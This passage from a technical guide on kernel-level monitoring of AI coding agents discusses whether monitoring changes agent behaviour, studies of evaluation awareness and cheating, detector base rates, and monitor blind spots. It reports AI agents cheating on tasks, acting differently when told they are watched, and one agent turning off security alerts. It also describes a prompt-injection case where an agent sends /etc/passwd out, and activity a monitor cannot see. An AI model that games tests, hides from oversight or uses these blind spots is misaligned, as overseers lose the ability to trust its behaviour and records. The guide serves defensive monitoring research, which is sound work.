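- **Order:** whether commands that ran in parallel finished in a different order.
- **Equivalence:** the margin, the reason for choosing it, and whether the whole 90% interval was inside it.

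## Testing whether the monitored AI behaves differently

A monitor can pass every timing test and still change what the agent does. A model picks its next step from the text the harness sends it, plus some random choice, so a monitor outside the agent can affect that step only by changing the text. This can happen in three ways:

- **Delay:** a command exceeds its time limit, or parallel commands finish in a different order, and the model reads different output.
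- **Discovery:** the agent comes across signs of the monitor during ordinary work.
- **Notice or inference:** someone tells the agent that it is being watched, or the model infers this from its task.

A model can also conclude that it is being watched when no monitor exists. If an odd task makes it suspect a test, removing the recorder won't make its behaviour more natural.

### When the machine gives different answers

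Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) provides the best evidence on the first route. Engineers ran the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six memory and processor settings. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest limits.

Part of the change came from containers that the system killed for using too much memory. But once the limits reached three times the recommended level, success rose faster than these failures fell, because the agent could use memory-intensive methods. On one task, some models began by installing a large set of Python packages, and under tight limits the container ran out of memory before the agent wrote any of its solution. On SWE-bench, where agents repair real software, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

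A monitor usually uses a small share of a machine's resources, so its effect should be much smaller than this, except on tasks that are already close to a limit. The monitor's memory and processor time should not count towards the limits of the agent's container. Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's replies were slower at busy times, but did not measure this formally.

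### When the agent comes across the monitor

An agent may interfere with monitoring without intending to hide its actions. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include the monitoring notifications and turned off security alerts. In a case like this, the monitor has changed the agent's behavior in a way that damages the record.

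The chance of discovery also depends on the model. According to Infobae, OpenAI finds that each generation is better at recognising tests, and that an environment that seemed real to one generation may seem artificial to the next. A test that showed no reaction to the monitor should therefore be repeated when the model changes.

### Experiments that tell a model it is watched

*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) is the closest published test of a monitoring notice. In each session, four copies of GPT-5.2 debated for ten rounds whether AI can be conscious. The 100 sessions differed only in the notice, with 20 sessions for each of five notices. Two notices said that the session was being monitored, and one of these named university researchers as the observers. A third said that an automated AI auditor was watching. The fourth said that nobody was watching, and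 the fifth said that researchers were the audience but were not monitoring the debate.

The main measure was the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Between the first and last rounds, this ratio rose by 24.9% when university researchers were said to be watching, 22.2% when the AI auditor was, 20.6% when nobody was, and 17.7% with the audience notice. The 4.3-point gap between the university notice and nobody watching has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 8.6 points, and it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Only the difference between the university and audience notices was significant.

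Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report almost identical averages for two sets of sessions, with three of the four matching to a tenth of a point. With 20 sessions per group and this much variation, averages from independent sets would normally differ by a point or two, so the two sets may not have been fully independent. The experiment also measured only writing style, and an agent can use more varied words while running the same commands.

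*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a smaller test that did measure actions. In a few days' work, peralice gave two of Anthropic's models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With that line, Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 53% instead of 57%. The results come from one task, chosen because an earlier test had suggested that this line would be the most revealing, and peralice calls them very tentative. Still, they suggest that one version of a model can react strongly to a sentence that hardly affected the previous version.

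A model's behavior may depend more on what it thinks the observer is looking for than on being observed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct objective improved its results substantially, while telling it a wrong objective made them substantially worse.

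The test measured whether agents respected warnings. All six models compared did worse in the test than in similar situations in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 points according to Infobae, although the usual worry is that models behave better when tested. The test and real situations were only roughly matched, so part of the gap may have another cause. When a model correctly guessed what the test measured, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it treated the genuine warning as a trick.

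This could explain why a single line affected Fable 5.2 but a plain statement did not affect OpenAI's agents. The line described the benchmark as measuring behaviour, which comes close to naming the objective. But the models and tasks also differed, and nobody has tested the two sentences side by side. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, an open model. It complied 24 to 46 points more often when it reasoned that a request was testing its abilities rather than its boundaries.

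### Tests that suppress evaluation awareness

Researchers can also change a model's awareness of being tested without changing its instructions. In steering, they find a pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, such as being tested, and strengthen or weaken it while the model runs. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) both strengthened and weakened models' awareness of being tested. This changed their behaviour, but the amount of change and whether it was for better or worse depended on the model and the task.

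Anthropic used steering to weaken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. This modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, according to the system card (the developer's safety report) as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Other tests showed limited effects. Anthropic suggests either that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that thinking "this could be a test" may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also have that thought in real use.

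The later card for Claude Mythos Preview is more relevant to monitoring because it covers sensitivity to monitoring separately from awareness of tests. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, suppressing these patterns again made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with the patterns suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering.

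Recent system cards report growing signs that models know they are being tested, but they seldom measure how much this changes behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a second AI to judge whether internal signs of test awareness were linked to a particular choice, and it found such links in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of what the model would have chosen without that awareness. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

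A model's silence about monitoring is weak evidence that it is unaware of being monitored. Anthropic says Mythos 5 does not always put this awareness into words. An observer can count how often an agent's messages mention monitoring, but this gives only a minimum for how often the agent is aware of it.

### What applies to a silent monitor

A search found no experiments comparing agents' behavior with and without a silent operating-system monitor. The experiments above showed the model a sentence or changed its internal activity, and a silent monitor does neither. If the agent never comes across the monitor and no delay changes a command's output, the model receives the same text as it would without the monitor. The fall from 34% to 7% is therefore not an estimate of the effect of installing an eBPF recorder.

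The experiments show that if the agent detected the monitor, its behavior could change substantially, in either direction, and differently in two versions of the same model. The change might also depend on the monitor's apparent purpose. A process that looked like a performance tool might have less effect than one that looked like a safety test, although nobody seems to have tested this.

A model may behave as if watched whether the recorder is on or off. Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, argue that a capable model has good reason to assume that someone may be evaluating its output at any time. If a model assumes this, a comparison of monitored and unmonitored runs would correctly show that the recorder made no difference, but it would not show how the model would behave if it were sure that nobody was watching.

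### Comparing runs when one group has no record

An observer can't use the monitor's record to test for a change in behaviour, because the unmonitored runs don't have one. Comparing it with a different kind of record from those runs would be misleading. For example, if the observer looked for unauthorised connections in the kernel log of the monitored runs and in the harness's log of the rest, the monitored agents would probably seem to misbehave more, only because the kernel log is more complete.

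The observer therefore needs a measure that works the same way in every group. There are three good candidates:

- **Final files:** after the agent has stopped, the observer copies its disk and checks, for example, whether it repaired the program or only edited the test.
- **Outside traffic:** a network tap can record the machine's connections in every run.
- **The harness's log:** this lists the agent's tool calls whether or not the monitor is installed.

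Each of these misses some activity, but the gaps are the same in every group. The agent's own summary is not a good measure. peralice found that Fable 5.2 sometimes described its solutions with numbers slightly different from those in its code.

Two groups can show whether behaviour changed, but a third helps to explain why. The observer assigns each run at random to one of these:

| Group | Monitor installed | Monitor recording |
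|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Inactive | Yes | No |
| Active | Yes | Yes |

In the inactive group, the monitor's files are in place and its process is running, but it has attached no probes. The difference between the first two groups is the effect of the monitor's presence. The difference between the inactive and active groups is the effect of recording, which is mostly delay, plus any signs that appear only while the monitor records. The harness's log can help separate the delay from those signs because it shows whether more commands timed out.

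Suppose each group has 200 runs, and the agent edits the test instead of repairing the program in 20% of runs without a monitor, 10% with an inactive one and 11% with an active one. The fall from 20% to 10% has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17 points, so the monitor's presence probably changed the agent's behaviour. The difference between 10% and 11% could easily be due to chance, so making the probes faster would not solve the problem. An observer who had run only the first and last groups might have tried it anyway, because those groups alone don't show whether the monitor's presence or its activity caused the change.

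None of the groups should receive a message about monitoring, not even a statement to the unmonitored agents that nobody is watching. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that such a statement is itself information, and that a human subject could reasonably doubt it. The wording can also matter. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that its developers had trained to print a marker when it recognised a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, while telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. To study the effect of such messages, the observer should run a separate experiment in which the monitor stays the same and only the message changes.

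The tasks should be copies of real work. If every agent recognises the task as a test, all three groups will behave as if watched, and the experiment will miss an effect that would appear in ordinary use. A company could avoid this by randomly assigning some of its real sessions to each group, with the network tap on throughout. The experiment would then measure the effect of adding the kernel monitor to a machine whose traffic the tap already records.

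### How many runs the experiment needs

This test needs a live model, because the stored replies that make timing tests much cheaper cannot change in response to the monitor. Live agents' behavior varies a lot between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a set of software repair tasks. An agent's score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Some variation remained even at the setting meant to remove random choice from the model's replies.

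For an action that occurs in a share p₁ of runs in one group and p₂ in another, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level requires about this many runs per group:

n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Share in one group | Share in the other | Runs per group |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 7% | 31 |
| 10% | 5% | 431 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,313 |
| 57% | 53% | 2,422 |

An effect as large as the one in Fable 5.2 would show up in an afternoon's testing, but the change in Fable 5.1 would take thousands of runs to confirm. Rare actions are the hardest to study and often matter most. A practical experiment might use 50 tasks and run each ten times per group. The observer should compare groups within each task, since some tasks offer far more opportunities to misbehave. Runs from the different groups should be mixed throughout the day so that slow periods at the model's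 provider affect them equally. Whoever judges the final files should not know which group they came from.

As in the timing tests, a finding of no difference needs a confidence interval. With 500 runs per group and a share of 10% in both, the 95% interval for the difference is about 3.7 percentage points either way. That rules out an effect like Fable 5.2's, but not a rise from 10% to 12%.

### Whether to tell the agent

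The main argument for telling an agent about the monitor is deterrence. If a notice reduces cheating from 34% to 7%, an operator who cares mostly about safe work has a good reason to use it. Brazilek and Ornament go further and propose making real deployments resemble safety tests, so that a model that behaves well only when tested can never be sure it is free to misbehave. They offer this as an idea for discussion and did not test it.

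An agent that has been told what the recorder is for is also less likely to shut it down while freeing memory. It also can't discover the monitor halfway through a project, which would leave a record of two kinds of behaviour with no clear boundary between them. Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, includes "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed", in a passage cheema quotes. If a model met that standard, disclosure would have no drawback.

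An unobtrusive monitor is useful because current models do not reliably behave the same when they are told they are being monitored. To learn how an agent behaves on machines without a monitor, an observer needs a record that such a notice has not influenced. A notice may also improve only the behaviour that the model thinks the observer is checking, or make things worse if the model guesses wrongly, as OpenAI's agents did. A low rate of misbehaviour after a notice could lead a company to remove other safeguards that it still needs.

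How to monitor the tests depends partly on where the company will use the agent. If every session will have a monitor and a notice, the tests should include both so that the records represent ordinary use. If some sessions will have neither, the company also needs records collected unobtrusively during tests.

A company that monitors only some sessions could make a sensible compromise by telling every agent that its work may be recorded, then choosing which sessions to record at random. The notice is true in every session and may deter some misbehaviour. Because every agent gets the same notice, it can't cause a difference between the recorded and unrecorded groups, so the company can keep comparing them during normal work. It is unknown whether "may be recorded" deters an agent as well as "is being recorded", but the company could test this by using each wording in a random half of the sessions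 it records.

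## Working out what the recorded events mean

A company that records its agents' sessions still has to decide which sessions need attention, and system calls alone often don't give enough information to decide. For example, the `connect` call in line 7 of the invented log could be part of a routine download or a leak of the project's source code.

Counting the calls helps only a little in telling attacks from harmless activity. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,225 harmless agent sessions with 1,358 in which an attack took effect. In both groups, the median session loaded 7 programs and contacted 11 outside addresses. The median number of calls to open files was 633 in the harmless sessions and 674 in the attacked ones.

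The groups differed mainly at the extremes. The 99th percentile for program loads was 63 in the harmless sessions and 23,453 in the harmful ones, probably because some attacks were meant to exhaust the machine's resources. An attack that reads one file and sends it once would look ordinary by these counts.

### Linking the model's words to events

AgentSight, a monitor Zheng and colleagues built, combines kernel events with the prompts and replies it copies at the encryption library. To work out which events each reply caused, it uses three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event follows a reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether the call's arguments contain a file name, web address or command from the reply.

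Suppose the reply requesting `make test | tail -20` reached the harness at 14:03:11.450, just before line 2 of the log. With a 500-millisecond window, timing links the reply to lines 2 to 5, and line 2 also contains the requested command word for word. The test program starts only after the compiler has finished, about 1.5 seconds after the reply, so lines 6 and 7 fall outside the window and only the program's ancestry links them to the request. The harness makes every edit itself, so ancestry can't show which reply led to line 8, but the file name `src/date.c` appears in the model's second reply.

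Each clue can fail. If the harness waits for a person to approve a command, the shell may start long after the window has closed. Two commands that run at once may both fall inside the window. A script can open a file whose name never appeared in the reply. Zheng and colleagues write that the clues together "definitively" establish cause and effect, but they don't report how often the links were correct.

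Linking an event to a session is much easier than linking it to a particular reply. King and colleagues ran each session in its own container with its own copy of `strace`. They checked 30 sessions, run three at a time, and none of the 8,240 recorded events carried another session's marker. They say that matching events to individual tool calls is harder and remains an open problem.

An investigator can also get the model's text from the harness's log, which avoids intercepting encrypted traffic. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes where OpenClaw stores its full conversation and tool history. Each entry has an identifier and a reference to its parent entry, so an investigator can put the conversation in order but still has to match it to the kernel's events. The agent may be able to overwrite these files, as in the tampering tests described earlier.

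After linking the events, AgentSight merges related ones into a structured log and gives it to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. The second model returns a written explanation and a confidence score. Analysts can treat the score as a probability only if someone has checked it against known cases. Without that check, explanations scored at 90% might be right nine times in ten or far less often.

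The combined record is also useful after something has gone wrong. According to *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), without a trace of an agent's decisions, it is hard to tell whether the agent followed planted instructions or made a harmful mistake. The damaged files could be identical in both cases, but the company would need to fix different things.

### AgentSight's three cases

Zheng and colleagues' first case was a prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material an agent reads. They asked a coding agent to download and build a C project. The project's README sent the agent to a web page containing a hidden instruction, presented as a necessary build step. The agent followed it, reading `/etc/passwd` and sending the contents to a collection server.

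The file `/etc/passwd` lists a Linux machine's user accounts. Modern systems normally keep the passwords elsewhere, and many harmless programs read the file to look up user names, so an alarm on every read would go off constantly. The suspicious part was the sequence, in which an agent that had been asked to build a project read the file and then sent it to a stranger. AgentSight recorded this sequence in the 521 events mentioned earlier and merged them into 37. The second model output a high-confidence attack score and an explanation that the actions did not fit the agent's stated goal.

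In the second case, a research agent called a web search tool with incorrect arguments, received an error and repeated the same call. AgentSight detected the unusual use of resources and passed the trace to the second model, which identified the repeated tool error as the cause. A simple rule that counts identical calls returning identical errors could probably have found this loop too, but the second model added an explanation that a developer could act on.

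In the third case, six coding agents worked as a team on one software project and produced 3,153 events after merging. Some agents, including those responsible for the interface and the tests, sometimes had to wait or retry because another agent had locked a file. Each agent's harness log might show only that the agent was slow, whereas a kernel monitor can record agents competing for the same file. Zheng and colleagues suggest that clearer roles could save time and model usage, but they don't report rerunning the team to check.

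These cases show that the method can work, but not how reliably. The paper gives no false-alarm rate (the share of harmless runs that a detector flags), and one detected attack is not enough to estimate a detection rate. The second model could probably also read the hidden instruction in the captured prompts, so it is unclear how much the kernel events contributed to the first result.

### Fixed rules, learned models and language-model judges

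A fixed rule specifies the forbidden events in advance. Lu and colleagues give the example of a rule that blocks an agent from sending anything over the network once it has read a sensitive file. Applying the rule doesn't require guessing the agent's intent, and anyone can check why it was triggered. However, an agent whose model runs on a provider's server has to send each tool result to that server. The rule would need an exception for that connection, and the file's contents could leave through it.

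General-purpose security rules also work poorly for agents. Falco is an open-source program that checks Linux activity against a list of rules, mostly intended for servers. A server that suddenly starts a shell may well be under attack, but coding agents start shells routinely. King and colleagues applied Falco's default rules to their sessions and found them only slightly better than guessing.

A monitoring system can learn what normal activity looks like from past records and flag departures from it. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) does this with operating-system provenance. Its system divides the record into 15-minute windows, learns which interactions between processes, files and network connections are normal on a particular set of machines, and has a language model investigate the rest. *TraceAegis* (2025) applies a similar idea to an agent's tool calls, flagging those that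 occur in an unexpected order or don't make sense together.

Normal activity is harder to define for a coding agent than for a web server, because each new request can require programs the agent has never used. A company could learn a separate pattern for each kind of task, but that takes work. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario. It also cites another detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that raised false alarms on 66.7% of harmless data.

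Other learned models train on labelled examples of both harmless and harmful sessions. A language model can also classify a session without such examples, using what it learned about programs, file names and attacks in earlier training. It is therefore better suited to unfamiliar tasks, but its results are harder to predict and each one takes more computing time.

King and colleagues compared rules, trained models and language-model judges as attack detectors on the same sessions. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code and recorded about 3,500 system events per session. The attacks included tampered tool servers, instructions hidden in files and web pages, and harmful requests from the user. Each detector used the kernel record, the application record (the conversation and the list of tools), or both.

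They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful session higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results for attack types absent from the training data.

| Detector | Kernel record | Kernel and application records |
|---|---|---|
| Falco's default rules | 0.572 | Not applicable |
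| XGBoost, a set of decision trees | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of numbers | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-80B, a language model given 14 labelled examples | 0.725–0.775 | 0.810 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model trained on the sessions | 0.922 | 0.791 |

The seven trained detectors scored between 0.63 and 0.72 on the application record alone, so the kernel record added a lot. The two records revealed different attacks. When a tampered tool silently copied credentials to a log file, the conversation contained no sign of it, whereas some attacks that only changed the text an agent read left little trace in the kernel record. Llama, however, did worse with both records than with the kernel record alone.

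The way King and colleagues labelled the sessions may favour the kernel record. They counted an attack as successful if a specified event appeared in the evidence, and for 70 of their 141 attack designs that event was in the kernel record. They partly addressed this by testing 239 attacks whose main signs were at least partly in the application record. The fine-tuned language models and pretrained table models still did better with the kernel record.

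Detectors can also learn patterns specific to one harness. When King and colleagues tested theirs on another model in a different harness, XGBoost scored 0.842 with both records, but TabPFN fell to 0.662. They traced most of the drop to the count of different file paths beginning with `/tmp`. Claude Code always writes temporary files there, but 57% of the sessions in the new harness had no such paths. An update to a company's own harness could cause the same problem without any change in the agent's behaviour.

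### When harmful runs are rare

More than a third of the sessions that King and colleagues scored were harmful. In ordinary use the share should be far smaller, which greatly changes what an alert means. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 95% of harmful runs and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs:

- 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 95 of them.
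- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

That makes 10,094 alerts, of which 95 are real, or about 1 in 106. In general, if a share *h* of runs is harmful, the detector catches a share *d* of those and flags a share *f* of harmless runs, the share of alerts that are real is

h × d / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

Because harmful runs are so rare, improving *d* hardly changes the result. Even if a detector caught every harmful run, only one in 101 of its alerts would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%, or one harmless run in 10,500.

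Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found this problem in all eleven evaluations they examined. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test data, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The researchers then tested several detectors on records of agents' tool calls and calculated the results for a 2% attack rate.

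The detectors in the table below include two trained models and AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta. AlignmentCheck uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. It gives the model the user's request and the agent's actions but not the outputs of tools, so the planted instruction never reaches the model. AgentDrift and AgentDojo are collections of agent runs with and without attacks. The last column applies the formula above to the measured rates.

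| Detector and test data | Attacks caught | False alarms | Real alerts if 2% of runs are harmful | Real alerts if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | About 1 in 2,500 |
| Neural network reading the order of calls, AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | About 1 in 660 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% | About 1 in 1,900 |
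| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% | About 1 in 430 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | About 1 in 3,600 |

These false-alarm rates are all well above the 1% in the worked example, and they depend heavily on the test data. AlignmentCheck with the same Claude model flagged 3.8% of harmless runs in one collection and 31.3% in the other. One likely reason is that 27% of the harmless AgentDrift runs were deliberately difficult. Abbasi and colleagues found that the logistic regression flagged 38.7% of those difficult runs but only 11.8% of ordinary ones. A company should therefore measure false alarms on its own agents' work, including occasional strange builds and large downloads.

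Near-perfect test results can also come from quirks in the data. One detector that read the full text of each run reached an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift. Abbasi and colleagues found "2026" in 74% of the harmless training runs and about 5% of those with attacks, a side effect of how the developers had generated the data. When they applied this detector to AgentDojo, it did no better than guessing. AlignmentCheck, which needed no training on either collection, reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo, although Meta had already used AgentDojo to evaluate it.

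A detector can be worth using even if most of its alerts are false, as long as they are quick to check. At a company with 1,000 agent runs a day, the detector in the worked example would raise about ten false alarms a day and a real alert roughly every ten or eleven days. If each alert took ten minutes to check, checking them would take about 100 minutes a day. Boredom may be the greater danger, since someone who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may also dismiss a real alert.

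A second check can reduce the work. If another detector with the same error rates examined the 10,094 alerts and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would pass on about 90 real alerts and 100 false ones. Almost half of the remaining alerts would be real, but the second check would miss five more harmful runs. Two detectors that read the same record will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second check would be more useful if it used different evidence, such as the developer's original request or the project's earlier test runs.

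The quickest way to investigate line 7 of the log is to check whether earlier runs of the same tests contacted the same server. If they did, the connection probably comes from the project rather than from anything the agent changed in this session. If they didn't, an investigator can look at how much data the program sent and which part of the test code opened the connection.

### Events with a known meaning

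Sometimes an observer can answer a question by checking for an event chosen in advance. Pirch and colleagues did this when they used eBPF to judge whether attacks on four OpenClaw-style agents had succeeded. For each attack, they specified the target event, such as a write to a protected file or a packet to a particular address. They didn't need to know why the agent had acted, because they checked only whether the event happened.

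Before every attempt, the researchers restored the agent's virtual machine to a saved clean state, started the agent and attached the monitor. They then installed a malicious skill (an add-on that tells the agent how to do something) or sent the agent messages. The attempt counted as a success if the monitor recorded the target event within a time limit. Without the clean state, a file left over from an earlier attempt could look like a new success.

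They tried 16 attacks, although some did not apply to every agent because some agents lacked the relevant feature. All four agents used the same language model, Qwen3.5-122b.

| Agent | Design | Attacks that applied | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | General-purpose | 16 | 16 |
| IronClaw | Focused on security | 12 | 7 |
| Nanobot | Deliberately small | 15 | 7 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a restricted container | 16 | 11 |

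Two attacks worked on all four agents. One obtained another user's data, and the other made the agent message someone it should not have contacted. NemoClaw resisted most attempts to reach protected parts of the host, but its container did little to separate one user's data from another's.

The researchers allowed up to three attempts and counted an attack as successful if any of them worked. An attack that works 30% of the time would have about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The table therefore shows which attacks are possible, but a single attempt could succeed much less often.

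The language model also mattered, more for some agents than for others. With GPT-5.5, the number of successful attacks on IronClaw fell only from 7 to 6, but on OpenClaw it fell from 16 to 5. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the model made little difference to a substantial part of the attacks, which fits the IronClaw results much better than the OpenClaw results. They did not adapt the OpenClaw attacks to the new models, so more of them might have worked with further effort.

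Kernel events reliably show whether an attack changed a file or contacted an address, but when the goal is to disclose information in a conversation, the observer also has to read the reply. In one of the failed attacks, an attacker asked IronClaw for another user's secret. GPT-5.5 carried out the file read but returned only a redacted version of the secret, so a monitor that counted the read as a successful attack would have been wrong.

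In ordinary use, the same events can be innocent, since a user may want the agent to change its configuration. A decoy avoids some of this ambiguity because no legitimate task should need it. *AgentShield* (2026) describes a detector that offers agents fake tools. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, it detected 117 of 129 successful attacks and raised no false alarms in 485 harmless runs. A kernel monitor could do something similar by watching a file of fake credentials, although an agent that searches every file in a directory would trigger it by accident.

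Even with no false alarms in 485 harmless runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.79%, by AgentShield's own calculation. At that rate, if 1 run in 10,000 were harmful, only about 1 alert in 88 would be real. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 38,000 harmless runs with no false alarms. A company could collect these runs during normal work by leaving the decoy in place and investigating every alert.

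## Which behaviours the monitor reveals and which it misses

A decoy file is useful because any program that opens it triggers a kernel event. Other behaviours leave weaker evidence, and some leave none. The table assumes that the monitor recorded the events recommended earlier and lost none during the period in question.

| Behaviour | Event that would show it | Confidence it allows |
|---|---|---|
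| Reading files outside the task | A successful read of a file outside the project | High that a process read the file; low that the model received its contents |
| Starting unexpected programs | A program start, with its path and arguments | High for the program; lower for what a script does inside it |
| Contacting unknown servers | A name lookup and a successful connection | High for the server; low for what the program sent, or where the data went next |
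| Altering test files | An opening for writing followed by a write, or a rename over the file | High that the file changed; low for whether the change was legitimate |
| Using unusual amounts of computation | Processor time per program, or a graphics processor's own usage counters | High for the amount; low for the purpose |
| Making a false statement | An event that contradicts the statement | High if the statement is about a recorded action; none otherwise |
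| Reasoning towards a goal | None, although repeated attempts at the same result are a clue | Low |

A statement can be false without being dishonest. In the earlier example of `make test | tail -20`, the model could believe its false claim that all tests pass, because the harness received only the exit status of `tail`. Many other statements can't be checked against any recorded event. If the model writes that a bug came from the way the program handles leap years, someone has to read the code to check.

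When the agent runs a script, for example with `python analyse.py`, the monitor records the files and servers that the script used but not its instructions, and the agent may delete the script afterwards. Saving a copy of each script when it starts would preserve the instructions with little overhead.

### Activity that leaves no event

After a program has read a file into its own memory, it can search, compress or encrypt the contents without another system call. The monitor records what went in and what came out, so an observer has to guess what happened in between. Some processors can also place part of a program in an enclave, a region of memory that the hardware hides even from the kernel. Kariuki and colleagues explain that when eBPF programs try to read this memory, they fail without reporting an error. Uprobes never attach to the code inside the enclave, because the program loads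 that code by a route the kernel does not check for probes. The monitor can still record system calls, because the part of the program outside the enclave has to make them for the enclave.

The monitor also misses the calculations a program runs on a graphics processor (GPU). The program passes data and instructions to the GPU through a driver, and the GPU then calculates without a system call for each step. The kernel's record can show which process opened the GPU and for how long, but not whether it was training a model or mining cryptocurrency. Tools for measuring performance have the same limit. Graczyk, Desbiolles and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Heterogeneous Performance Analysis for Scientific Workloads*, tested eBPF probes for a profiler at the physics laboratory CERN and left support for GPUs to future work.

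Two processes that share a region of memory can also exchange any amount of data through it without producing events after the setup. Likewise, once a process has mapped a file into memory, its reads from that mapping produce no events. An observer should therefore assume that the process may have read the whole file, and may have changed it if the mapping allowed writing.

Linux programs can also use io_uring to queue input and output requests in memory shared with the kernel, so they don't need a system call for each operation. A monitor that hooks only system calls can miss the individual operations. Hooks at the kernel's security checks can still record many of them, including file openings and connections. The monitor should at least record when a process creates an io_uring queue. If the agent's tools don't need io_uring, the operator can turn it off.

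The monitor cannot record what happens on another computer, even with better kernel hooks. If an agent uploads code to a hosting service, the service may build it, test it and send it to customers, but the monitor on the agent's machine records only one permitted connection. Any record of the later steps would be in the service's logs.

The monitor usually does not reveal the model's reasoning. An observer can infer a goal from a series of actions, but different goals can produce the same series.

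### The limits of Agent-Warden

Cui and colleagues acknowledge several of these gaps in Agent-Warden, which marks every process and file an agent may have influenced. The monitor does not follow queued operations, memory-mapped files, or information that programs pass through the timing of their actions. It also has no access to the prompts.

Agent-Warden leaves tracking through pipes, local sockets, shared memory and network connections to future work. The pipe in `make test | tail -20` causes no trouble because both programs descend from the agent and are already marked. But if the agent sends a request through a local socket to a background service that was already running, the mark does not follow the request. The Docker daemon works this way, so the rules could lose track of the containers that an agent asks it to start.

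Marks on files can also disappear, because Agent-Warden attaches them to the kernel's in-memory copy of the inode. The kernel may discard that copy when memory runs short, and always loses it in a restart. The mark lasted for tens of seconds in the test described earlier, but a file that sits unused for a week might lose its mark. Cui and colleagues suggest storing the marks on disk, which would add work.

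The rule for exits can mark the wrong process, because if a child outlives its parent, it may pass its mark to `systemd` when it exits. Every service that `systemd` started afterwards would then inherit the mark under the rule for creation, and the marks would soon be of little use.

Cui and colleagues assume that the kernel is trustworthy and that the agent has not gained control of it. Designers of kernel monitors often make this assumption, but agents have since violated it outside the laboratory.

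### The firewall alerts at Alibaba

Alibaba's researchers trained a model called ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. According to their report, *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers early one morning. The violations included attempts to reach the internal network, and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

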